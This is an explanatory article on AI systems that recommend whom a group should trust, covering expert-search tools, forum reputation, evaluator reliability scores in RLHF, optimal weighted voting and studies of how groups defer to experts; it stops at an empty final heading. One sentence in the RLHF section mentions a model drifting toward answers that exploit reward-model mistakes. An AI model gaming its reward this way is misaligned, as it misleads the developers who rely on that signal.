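# AI systems that recommend whom a group should trust or defer to

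## What it means for an AI system to recommend whom to trust

An expertise recommender ranks, scores or names people so that others know whose judgment to rely on. It directs users to a person who then has to supply the answer, whereas ordinary search software returns the answer itself. Companies use these systems to find specialists on their staff, forums use them to identify trusted contributors, and AI developers use them to choose the people whose judgments train new models.

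If two engineers disagree about whether to upgrade their company's payment database before or after a release, and their manager cannot tell who is right, someone might ask the company's AI assistant who knows most about databases. If the assistant is Microsoft's Copilot, its answer may draw on a service called People Skills, which assigns skills to employees. According to Microsoft, the service uses job titles, signs of who works with whom, and key phrases from emails, meetings and documents. A language model then picks the closest matches from a fixed list of skills. An employee who writes a document on front-end development (building the part of a website that visitors see) might be tagged with "React", a popular tool for that work, although this step does not check whether the employee can use it.

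The service recomputes its tags roughly every 30 days and ignores activity older than 90 days. Suppose engineer A wrote the upgrade plan last month, while engineer B rescued the same database from a failed upgrade two years ago and has worked on other things since. The service counts A's plan but not B's rescue, even though B may well be the better person to ask. B can add the skill by hand, and a suitable job title would also help.

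Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills* warns that the signals may not fully reflect a person's abilities, tells employees that they can confirm or reject each tag, and says the system is not designed for promotion or pay decisions. The stated aim is for the system to be "accurate in aggregate". That is reasonable for mapping a whole workforce, but the team needs the system to be accurate about two people.

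### Expertise, credibility and status

For the team, expertise means how often a person's judgments on a given kind of question are right, or how close they come. Expertise on one kind of question may not extend to another. *Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow* (2019) gives an example from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers earn reputation points. Some questions drew replies that linked to the official reference manual for Android, Google's phone software. The people who asked those questions had a median reputation of 1,063.5 points, against 86 for those who asked the other questions in the sample. Many of them were outsiders to Android who had earned their points in another subject, often Apple's rival system.

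Measuring expertise directly requires ground truth, the correct answers to check judgments against. The database team doesn't have those answers when it asks whom to trust. So a recommender usually estimates something easier to observe, and there are two common candidates.

Credibility is how far others believe a person, whether or not that person deserves it. Status is a person's standing in a group, which affects how much the group hears from them. In *Consensus-building conversation leads to neural alignment*, a 2024 study in which groups had to agree on an explanation of film clips, participants whom others saw as high in status spoke more (a correlation of 0.65), and their groups rated them as more influential (0.74). Status can be evidence of expertise, since people sometimes earn a senior post by being right. Prestige bias means giving fame, rank or affiliation more weight than it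 deserves as evidence of expertise.

Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough* (2007) summarises an experiment by Melissa Thomas-Hunt and Katherine Phillips showing that people can have expertise without being seen as experts. Participants first worked alone, ranking items by their importance for escaping an Australian bushfire. The researchers counted as "experts" the participants whose rankings came closest to one by survival specialists. They then put one expert, male or female, in each group and asked the group for a joint ranking. Men and women had done equally well alone, but the groups judged the female experts to be *less* expert than the female non-experts, and groups with a female expert performed worse than groups with a male one. The task was stereotypically male, and earlier research suggests that the pattern partly reverses on stereotypically female tasks.

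Two recommenders built for the group in that room could both label their output "top expert" and name different women. A system with access to the specialists' list would name the woman who came closest to it, while a system that asked members to rate one another would place her below women who knew less.

Status and credibility also reinforce each other. In *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, Bunderson (2003) studied self-managed production teams at a large technology firm and found that status cues shaped whom members saw as experts, and that these perceptions explained the link between the cues and members' influence. A recommender that learns from influence in meetings therefore learns at best indirectly who is right, because influence depends on perceived expertise, and status cues shape that perception.

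### A name, a ranking or a set of weights

Recommenders also differ in how much information they give the person who asks. Suppose the engineers disagree about how long the upgrade will take. Three of them estimate 10, 14 and 30 days, and a recommender gives them scores of 50, 30 and 20.

If the system names only the top scorer, the manager plans for 10 days. This is deference, which means adopting another person's judgment in place of one's own. A ranking also tells the manager whom to ask when the first person is on holiday, but it doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Scores of 50, 49 and 1 would produce the same ranking, but the second engineer's estimate of 14 days should then worry the manager much more. If the system gives weights, every estimate counts. Using the scores as percentages, the combined estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 30 = 15.2 days. Giving someone's estimate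 extra weight is a weaker form of deference. On a yes-or-no question, this becomes a weighted vote.

Weighting people's opinions uses more of the available information than naming one person to trust, but the system has to know how much better one judge is than another, not just who is best. People aren't good at judging this unaided. A 2017 review, *Making better decisions in groups*, reports that groups can decide better when they weight each opinion by its reliability, but that people tend to mistake someone who can talk at length about a subject for an expert in it.

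### Four forms in use

The opening case is an example of expert search inside organisations. Another is *Expert Search* from Glean, a company that sells workplace search. It answers queries such as "expert in network security issues" by ranking colleagues on the documents they have written, the tickets (logged faults and requests) assigned to them and other contributions. Glean's ready-made prompt *Find subject matter experts* has the assistant list five knowledgeable people, explain each choice and supply their email addresses. *Announcing People Skills general availability and new Skills agent* (Mighell, 2025) puts Microsoft's built-in list at more than 16,000 skills and gives finding experts as one use of the agent built on it. Copilot now shows the skills that employees share when a colleague asks it a question about people, and Microsoft has extended skill inference to its E3 and E5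 enterprise licences.

*Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested how well language models can tell what colleagues know. Seven models were given 27,188 Slack messages that 43 people at one company wrote over seven and a half years. The models extracted skill terms and judged how strong the evidence was that each person knew them. Twenty-seven of the 43 people then rated themselves on the same terms from 0 to 100. The models' estimates differed from these self-ratings by 21 to 33 points on average. Errors tended to be large for people with very short message histories, but beyond that, having more messages did not steadily reduce the error. These were 2025 models, and current ones may come closer. However, even a model with zero error on this test would only have reproduced people's opinions of themselves, which can also differ from their actual expertise.

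Forums usually indicate whom to trust with a public score. Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?* describes its score, called reputation, as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you", which is almost a definition of credibility. An upvote on an answer adds 10 points, acceptance by the person who asked adds 15, and a downvote subtracts 2. Higher scores unlock privileges, up to many of the tools that moderators have.

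Employers and researchers have treated Stack Overflow reputation as a measure of skill. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues (2021) studied 93,053 users who had at least 1,000 points each, using data up to March 2017. Most (78.5%) had earned the majority of their points from upvotes on answers, but 13.8% had earned the majority from upvotes on questions. The median user earned 12% of their points from a single answer and none from 35% of their answers. Reputation was a better indicator of expertise among the highest-scoring users, who earned most of their points by answering. At the time, an upvote on a question was worth 5 points. It is now worth 10, the same as an upvote on an answer, so asking accounts for a larger share of reputation today if voting habits have stayed the same.

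A newer way to find experts is to ask a general-purpose chatbot, for example for the leading physicists in some field. Older search systems for scholars ranked people from databases of publications and citations. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) point out in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, their audit of 22 language models, that a model instead composes names from patterns in its training text. As a result, it can recommend a scholar who does not exist.

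The remaining form is the least visible to the public. AI developers need many evaluators, people who rate, label or compare items, including AI model outputs. Platforms recruit and test these evaluators and track their work. A platform can mix in items whose answers it already knows, or check how often one evaluator agrees with the rest. From these checks it can compute a reliability score, a number that estimates how reliable an evaluator's judgments are, and use it to decide who gets more work and whose labels count for more.

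### How human judgments train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on good answers that people have written. After both steps it may still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe replies, and ideal answers are slow and expensive to write. People can pick the better of two answers much more easily, so reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

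An evaluator sees a question and two answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a person asked who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The record contains only this preference, so nobody can tell from it whether the person chose that answer for the name, the caution or the greater length.

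From many thousands of such choices developers train a reward model, a model that predicts which outputs people would prefer. It gives every answer a score, *r*, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, since adding five points to every answer's score would not change any of them.

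The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model close to its earlier version, because otherwise it can drift towards answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model. No person needs to read the answers during this last step, because the reward model replaces the evaluators.

That formula has no term for who made a comparison. Suppose 100 people judge the same two pieces of computer code, and 70 beginners prefer the first while 30 specialists prefer the second. Fitted to this pair alone, the reward model scores the first piece about 0.85 points higher. If the developer counts each specialist three times, the second piece wins 90 to 70 and scores about 0.25 points higher. The main model would then learn to write different code from the same judgments.

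Besides human comparisons, Liu and colleagues cover methods in which an AI model supplies the feedback and methods that reward answers a program can verify, such as the result of a calculation. Another variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but learns from the same kind of comparisons, so it still matters who made them.

### From a ranking to an oversight signal

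In the database team example, the assistant names engineer A, so the manager takes the decision to A, and B's objection gets five minutes at the end of a meeting. A then writes up the decision. People Skills uses documents as one of its inputs when it recomputes its tags the following month, so A's note strengthens A's claim to the database skill, while B's record stays empty. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's output changes the data used to compute its next output. The choice of inputs makes the loop possible, but its effect in a real company could be tiny.

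The same sequence can extend to the training of AI. A system ranks people, the ranking changes whose judgments others ask for and act on, somebody records those judgments, and developers use the record to train or check the next system. The judgments then serve as an oversight signal, which means human judgments that developers use to train, correct or approve an AI system.

Some of these links are much more direct than others. Advice that A gives in a corridor may never reach a training set. A highly voted forum answer is more likely to, because language models learn from public text. On an evaluator platform the link is nearly direct, because the reliability score helps determine who makes the comparisons used as training data.

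A group can discover a bad ranking if the correct answer later becomes known, as when the upgrade fails and the team remembers what B said. But evaluators also judge whether a summary is fair or a refusal was too cautious. The developer can often check those judgments only against the judgments of other evaluators, whom the same platform may have selected by the same score.

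## How much weight a better judge should get

The scores of 50, 30 and 20 in the database example were arbitrary. For yes-or-no questions there is a formula for what such scores should be, provided the recommender knows how accurate each person is. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published it in 1982, and Bernard Grofman, Guillermo Owen and Scott Feld also gave it in 1983. A person who is right with probability p gets the weight

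log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. The group adds up the weights behind "yes" and the weights behind "no" and goes with the heavier side.

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Someone who is right half the time is no better than a coin flip and gets zero weight. Someone who is right 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.20, because reversing their answers is as good as following a judge who is right 90% of the time.

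The formula assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that people's errors are independent. The first two assumptions are easy to relax, since doing so only shifts the total at which the group should switch from "no" to "yes". Independence is harder to relax, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, single it out as the truly restrictive assumption.

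The logarithm comes from the way votes change the odds. Suppose a judge with accuracy 0.9 says "yes". That happens 90% of the time when the answer is yes and 10% of the time when it is no, so the vote makes "yes" nine times as likely as "no". If a judge with accuracy 0.6 then says "no", that divides the odds by 1.5, leaving 6 to 1. If the judges' errors are independent, each new vote multiplies or divides the odds in this way. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives a weighted vote. No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the likelier answer for every pattern of votes.

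### One strong judge and two weak ones

Take three people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- the best member and exactly one other are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
- only the two weaker members are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

A majority vote of the three would therefore be right 79.2% of the time. The group would do better to follow its best member, who is right 90% of the time. The formula gives the same result, since the best member's weight of 2.20 is more than the other two members' weights combined (0.41 + 0.41). Outweighing the best member would take six opponents who are each right 60% of the time, or two who are each right more than 75% of the time.

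Suppose the group doesn't know who its best member is and follows whomever a recommender names. If the recommender names the best member with probability r and otherwise names one of the weaker two, the group is right with probability 0.9r + 0.6(1 − r). This exceeds the 79.2% from majority vote only if r is above 0.64. A recommender that finds the best member 60% of the time does nearly twice as well as chance, but the group would still do better by majority vote.

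Leaving out ties, when an AI system assigns positive weights to three voters, either one person outweighs the other two combined or the result is a plain majority vote. Small errors in the weights therefore often make no difference, but an error that gives the wrong person more weight than the other two combined lets that person decide alone.

### What shared errors do

Adding the weights is correct only if the votes are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose A is right 70% of the time, and B and C are each right 65% of the time. B and C have a combined weight of 1.24 against A's 0.85, so if all three judge independently, B and C should overrule A when they agree. A majority vote is then right 74.1% of the time. But if B and C both repeat the same blog post, they always agree, and the majority vote is right only 65% of the time. Together they should get the weight of one person, 0.62, so the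 group should follow A.

In general, the group needs to know, for each answer, how likely the whole pattern of votes would be if that answer were correct. Individual accuracies aren't enough to work this out. In the extreme case, where everyone's vote comes from the same signal, *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* notes that the group is no more accurate than a single voter, however many people vote.

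Shared errors also make agreement look more reassuring than it is. If five independent judges with an accuracy of 0.7 all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. If they all copy one source, they are right 70% of the time, and someone who sees only the five votes can't tell the two cases apart. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make this point about panels of AI models, but their basic model applies equally to human jurors. They also cite experiments in which people and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

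A group can score its members by how much each one improves the group's accuracy. A weaker judge who makes unusual mistakes can then score higher than a stronger judge who makes the same mistakes as everyone else. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* tested a score of this kind on 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events. Weighting people by their contribution produced more accurate group forecasts than weighting them equally or by individual accuracy alone.

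### Why estimated weights can lose to equal ones

A recommender has to estimate each judge's accuracy, for example from test questions with known answers. A later section covers how to estimate it without them. When the judges' accuracies differ widely, this takes little data. In the group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, suppose the system names whoever scores highest on a test and breaks ties at random. With three questions, it finds the best member about 67% of the time, just over the 64% needed for deferring to the named member to beat a majority vote. With ten questions, it finds the best member about 90% of the time.

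For the group with accuracies of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.65, a plain majority vote is the best possible rule if the errors are independent, so a recommender can't improve the group's accuracy but can lower it. Suppose one of the weaker members gets nine out of ten test questions right and the other two people get six each. The formula assigns weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the group always follows that member, and its accuracy falls from 74.1% to 65%. Such luck isn't rare, since a person with an accuracy of 0.65 scores nine or ten out of ten about 9% of the time. A perfect score is even worse, because log(1/0) is infinite and the member gets infinite weight.

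Berend and Kontorovich note that when accuracies have to be estimated, no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies. There is a best rule if the system starts from an assumption about how accuracy varies between people, but the rule depends on that assumption. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but they avoid the noise of estimating accuracy from a short test. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal weights for combining language models were competitive as long as every model was strong, but became fragile when noisy models were added.

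### Averaging a few good judges

A related rule applies to numerical estimates, such as the number of days an upgrade will take. If people's errors are independent and nobody tends to guess too high or too low, each person's weight should be proportional to 1/s², where s is the typical size of their errors (the standard deviation). If one person's errors are typically half as large as another's, the best weights are 80% for the first person and 20% for the second, so even a clearly worse estimate is worth including. But if the two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better judge should get all the weight.

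Averaging helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, and most of the gain comes from the first few people added. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes a classroom exercise in which students guess the value of the nickels that fit in a bottle (the answer is $69). One student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two students' guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30.

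This suggests a compromise between following one expert and averaging everybody, which is to rank people by past accuracy and take a simple average of the top few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by professional economists. The table shows how far the error fell below the average judge's when the ranking used people's whole past record. The last row averages the results for groups of two to ten people.

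| Whose estimate to use | Laboratory questions | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Best past performer | 25% | 10% |
| Average of a few top performers | 42% | 24% |

Small groups clearly beat the best past performer in both kinds of data. Their lead over the average of everyone was too small to rule out chance, except among the economists when they were ranked on only the latest round. The published paper, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), extended the analysis to 90 data sets and recommends groups of about five.

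Relying on the single best performer works badly partly because finishing first takes luck as well as skill. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. Over the next six months, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Using a small group of top performers reduces this risk, because the ranking only has to identify some of the better people.

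The number of judges selected still matters. In one set of interest-rate forecasts by 11 economists, averaging all the forecasts gave a mean error of 0.48 percentage points. Averaging only the previous round's top two each round gave 0.51, the top three 0.47 and the top six 0.46. These differences are small, but a user who trusted only the top two would have done worse than one who ignored the ranking and averaged everyone.

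### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's Classical Model is the most heavily tested system for weighting experts by their performance. Governments and researchers have used it for questions about volcanoes, nuclear safety and rising seas, where nobody can check the answers in time.

The analyst first asks each expert to estimate about ten quantities from their field. The expert doesn't know the true values, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert judges uncertainty well, 90% of the true values should fall between the low and high numbers, split evenly around the middle one.

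The analyst then calculates each expert's accuracy score, which is the probability that someone whose probabilities were exactly right would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true answer by giving an enormous range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score falls below a cut-off. Finally, the analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the real question.

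*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts passed a conventional statistical test of whether their stated probabilities were right. The differences between experts don't look like pure luck. When the researchers randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, the real panel's average accuracy score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels' scores in 20 of 49 studies, whereas chance would produce two or three such results.

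*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested whether performance weights help on new questions. It set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies on the product of the two scores. The gain came from narrower ranges. On the accuracy score alone, performance weights did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

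The same paper reports that, for single best guesses, performance weighting reduced the typical error by a factor of 1.65 compared with averaging the experts' median estimates. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights reduced it by a factor of 1.46. Performance weighting therefore adds a factor of only about 1.13, and most of the benefit comes from asking experts how uncertain they are.

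Critics have disputed the results for almost two decades. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the early tests, which removed one question at a time, recomputed the weights and predicted the missing answer. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

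Colson and Cooke reply that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. If one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%, then after equal numbers of heads and tails they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining flips favour the first expert four to one, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the test gives extra weight to whichever expert was wrong about the missing item. This seems a fair objection to the early tests. The later ones held back a fifth of the questions, which should weaken the effect, though I don't expect it to vanish.

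 Any bias that remains would count against performance weights, which makes their 42 wins more impressive.

Other critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise reliably enough to justify unequal weights. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke replies to two of them, Bolger and Rowe, that they didn't use the public data on how experts had performed. But individual weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights for every possible choice of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The evidence therefore supports the method more than it supports any particular set of weights.

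A newer criticism is that errors can be shared across *questions*. If several test questions ask about the same economic shock in different regions, one surprise can make a good expert look wrong on all of them. Calleo (2026) simulated this problem in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, and the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would.

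### How a novice can choose between experts

All of these methods need someone who can mark the answers. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a novice who can't follow the subject can do when two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties such as credentialing bodies think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

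Goldman is most hopeful about track records, because novices can later check some expert claims. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still look at the sky on the day. Checking track records is a way to estimate p in the formula, with the same risk of being misled by a short record.

If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, they are equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so their agreement leaves the odds unchanged and each follower gets a weight of log 1 = 0. Further experts add evidence only to the extent that they would have noticed a mistake by the first expert.

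Judging the arguments directly is much harder for a novice. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives a simple model of a judge who rates experts by how often they agree with the judge's own answers. If the judge is right 60% of the time, an expert who is 90% accurate seems to be 58% accurate (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and an expert who is 60% accurate seems to be 52% accurate. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 6, so the novice needs far more questions to detect it. A novice who is right 50% of the time sees no difference between the experts, and one who is right less often than that ranks them backwards.

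### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Once a novice has found an authority, they still have to decide what to do with their own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's judgment should *replace* the novice's own reasons for or against the claim. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the main argument for this view, then asks whether it extends to AI systems. The argument is that if an authority is reliably more accurate than the novice, the novice risks becoming less accurate by mixing in their own reasons.

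For a yes-or-no decision with one authority, the mathematics supports Zagzebski. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that when two judges are both better than chance, the best rule is to follow the more accurate one. If your accuracy is 0.6 and the authority's is 0.9, the authority is right in six out of seven disagreements. Overruling them because you feel sure this time will usually be a mistake, unless that feeling has been reliable in the past.

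The rival view, which philosophers call the total evidence view, is that an authority's judgment is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. The best argument for it is that authorities can overlook things. A patient may know about an allergy that isn't in the doctor's notes, and the doctor's excellent average record is weak evidence that the doctor is right in that case. Lange also reports Jennifer Lackey's objection that people in a corrupt community who have replaced their own reasons with a leader's may have little basis for noticing that the leader is wrong.

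The mathematics supports this view when the question is how confident to be. If you and the authority make independent errors, the authority has a 93% chance of being right when you agree and an 86% chance when you disagree. You should normally follow the authority in both cases, but if a wrong "yes" is so harmful that you should act only above 90%, you should act on the authority's "yes" only when you agree with it. Your opinion can also matter when there are several advisers, since two people with accuracies of 0.8 who agree should overrule one with 0.9.

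How much your own opinion adds depends on whether it contains anything the authority has missed. If your reasons are a less complete version of theirs, your opinion adds no information and should get zero weight, as Zagzebski's view implies. The earlier example with numerical estimates works the same way. The worse judge deserved 20% of the weight when the errors were independent, and none when their correlation was 0.5.

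Lange proposes deferring by default, but holding back when the question lies outside the authority's field, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when a comparable authority disagrees, or when you have evidence the authority probably hasn't considered. The third condition already applies to the manager whose two database engineers disagree. Zagzebski's view also leaves the manager to judge whom to trust, because deferring replaces only the manager's reasons about the upgrade. For example, remembering that B rescued the database two years ago can still change which engineer counts as the authority.

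## How groups recognise their experts and respond to being told who they are

The weights in the previous section help a group only if it applies them. A group may not know who its best judge is, or may know and still not follow that person. In the database team, everyone might agree that B understands failed upgrades best, but B could still lose the argument because A is the team lead or because the others want a plan everybody can accept. An expertise recommender can name B, but the members still decide how much to rely on B's judgment.

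### Recognising an expert and following one

Even a group that recognises its best member may not follow that person every time. If the earlier group, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, defers to its best member on 60% of questions, regardless of who is right, and takes a majority vote on the rest, it is right about 86% of the time. If it instead follows one of the weaker members on the rest, it is right 78% of the time, slightly less than if it had always voted (79.2%). So a recommender could identify the best member every time and still leave the group no more accurate than if it had always voted.

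*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) says that human teams reliably perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is. It cites *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (Bonner, Baumann and Dalal, 2002), among other work, for this claim, but its own experiments use teams of language models.

Pappu and colleagues limit the claim to problems where a member who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. In one classic exercise, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. A member who knows that the Moon has no global magnetic field can explain why a compass is useless there, and the others can accept the explanation without deferring to anyone. A member with a well-founded hunch about how long an upgrade will take has much less to show the others. A recommender matters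 most in cases like the upgrade, because the group can't check the expert's reasoning, but the claim also gives the least reason to expect the group to defer there.

It also matters how many members know who the expert is. In *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, Baumann and Bonner (2013) had groups make a decision about a fictional company. They made one member of each group the expert by giving that person more information than the rest, and varied how many members knew who the expert was before the discussion. Groups discussed information that only one person held much more thoroughly when a majority knew who the expert was than when half or fewer did. Their weighting of information improved once when a single member knew and again when a majority did.

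If the same holds at work, a team would get part of the benefit when a recommender tells only the manager who the experts are, and nearly all of it when the recommender tells most of the team. Members' ratings of one another's expertise followed neither pattern, so a company that tested its recommender by asking staff "who is the expert here?" could miss a change in how its teams share and weigh information.

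### How people weight a partner's opinion

Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, studied people who could see exactly how good their partner was. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes the procedure. The researchers put 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China into pairs, and each pair did the same visual task 256 times. Both men watched a display for two short intervals, one of which contained a faint target. With a screen between them, each reported which interval he thought contained the target and how confident he felt. If they disagreed, one of them was picked at random as arbitrator and decided for the pair.

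The arbitrator's decisions show how much weight he gives his partner. Suppose confidence in the first interval is positive, confidence in the second is negative, and he adds his own confidence to his partner's multiplied by a weight. If his own confidence in the first interval is 2 and his partner's confidence in the second is 4, a weight of 1 gives 2 − 4 = −2, so he should switch to the second interval. With any weight below 0.5, he should keep his own answer. Many weights fit a single decision, but only a narrow range fits his choices over many disagreements. Mahmoodi and colleagues estimated this weight and compared it with the one that would have made the joint decisions most accurate.

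The better partner should discount the other man's opinion by giving it a weight below 1, and the weaker partner should give the other's opinion a weight above 1. In practice, both gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, however far apart they were in ability. Mahmoodi and colleagues call this equality bias, and they found it in all three countries.

According to Medical Xpress, the better partner was right about 70% of the time and the weaker one about 30%. These figures must cover only the disagreements, in which exactly one of the two men was right. When the better partner arbitrated, he still chose the other man's answer more than 40% of the time. When the weaker partner arbitrated, he chose the better man's answer only about half the time.

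If the better partner knows only that he is right in 70% of disagreements, he should always keep his own answer. Medical Xpress suggests that he should have given way in 30% of them, to match how often the other man was right, but doing this at random would make the pair right only 58% of the time. Giving way in a random 40% would lower this to 54%. He should give way only when something about the particular case favours his partner, such as the partner's unusually high confidence. Each man did know how confident the other was, so their real results may have been better than these figures.

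The bias persisted when the researchers showed both men their performance throughout the test, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker one to widen the gap, and when they paid for correct decisions. The first result is the most worrying for anyone building a recommender, because the men already had roughly the information that a perfectly accurate recommender would provide. However, the pairs were strangers judging faint shapes on a screen, with little at stake, and a pair has no majority that could support its better member.

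Bahador Bahrami, the study's senior author, suggests that people may share decisions to share the blame for mistakes, and that weaker members may want their view represented so that they feel included. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that treating everyone as equal may avoid conflict. If people share decisions mainly to share blame, a recommender might make them more willing to defer than a display of scores would, because a team that follows a named expert can later blame the system for a bad choice. This effect wouldn't depend on whether the system had named the right person.

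The same bias shows up with numerical estimates. In *Who Gains More*, pairs estimated positions on a number line, first privately and then jointly. They averaged their private answers to get the joint one, and did better than their better member only when the two were similarly skilled and accurate enough on average. This fits the rule from the previous section that equal weights are right for equally good judges and increasingly wrong as the gap between them grows.

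However, in experiments by the economists Conlon, Mani and colleagues, participants systematically gave less weight to other people's information than to their own. This could explain why a weaker partner fails to defer, but not why a better partner gives way too often. Equality bias explains both. A recommender may therefore have to persuade the weaker members to listen more and the expert to insist more, but telling a group "ask B" addresses only the first.

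### What makes people defer to the better judge

Some groups do learn from feedback. In an experiment by Golnaz Tajeddin and colleagues, whose abstract appears on Social Science Space (2011), groups worked on a task whose correct solution they couldn't readily verify. When members received feedback on performance, they gradually formed a view of each colleague's expertise, which shifted the balance of influence in the group. This is compatible with Mahmoodi and colleagues' findings, because influence can move towards the better judge and still fall well short of the best weight.

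Whether people decide privately before discussing a case also seems to matter. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* (2016), Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues had pairs search a display for the item that didn't match the others. In one condition, each person first made a private decision, and the pair discussed the case only if they disagreed. In the other, the pair negotiated an answer straight away, without making private decisions. The researchers then covertly added visual noise to one partner's display, which made that person less reliable.

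When the partners first made their decisions privately, the pairs gave the less reliable partner too much credit and their joint performance suffered. When they negotiated immediately, the more reliable partner dominated the decisions and performance improved. One possible reason is that people find it harder to drop an answer once they have committed to it.

People who negotiate from the start, without first deciding privately, no longer supply independent votes. Hertz and colleagues accept that social influence may hold a group back under ideal conditions, but argue that it protects groups whose members differ in ability. A recommender could avoid the trade-off by collecting private answers and weighting them itself, so that nobody has to defer to anyone in person. The group would have to accept the combined answer, however, and its members would lose whatever they might have learned by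 arguing.

How people express confidence also affects how well they decide together. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes experiments in which pairs discussed a similar visual task after researchers had added noise to one partner's signals. The pairs did worse than their better member, even when the noise always affected the same person and made his performance consistently poor. This disadvantage disappeared when partners communicated their confidence through a non-verbal system supplied by the experimenters. But pairs whose members were equally skilled gained less from that system than from free conversation.

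This suggests that the format of a discussion should depend on how much the members differ in ability. A recommender that can estimate this difference could advise a team to talk freely when its members are about equally good, and to submit ratings on a common scale when one of them is much better. It would need less certainty to give this advice than to name one person to follow, although nobody seems to have tested the approach.

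### Confidence, gender and formal power

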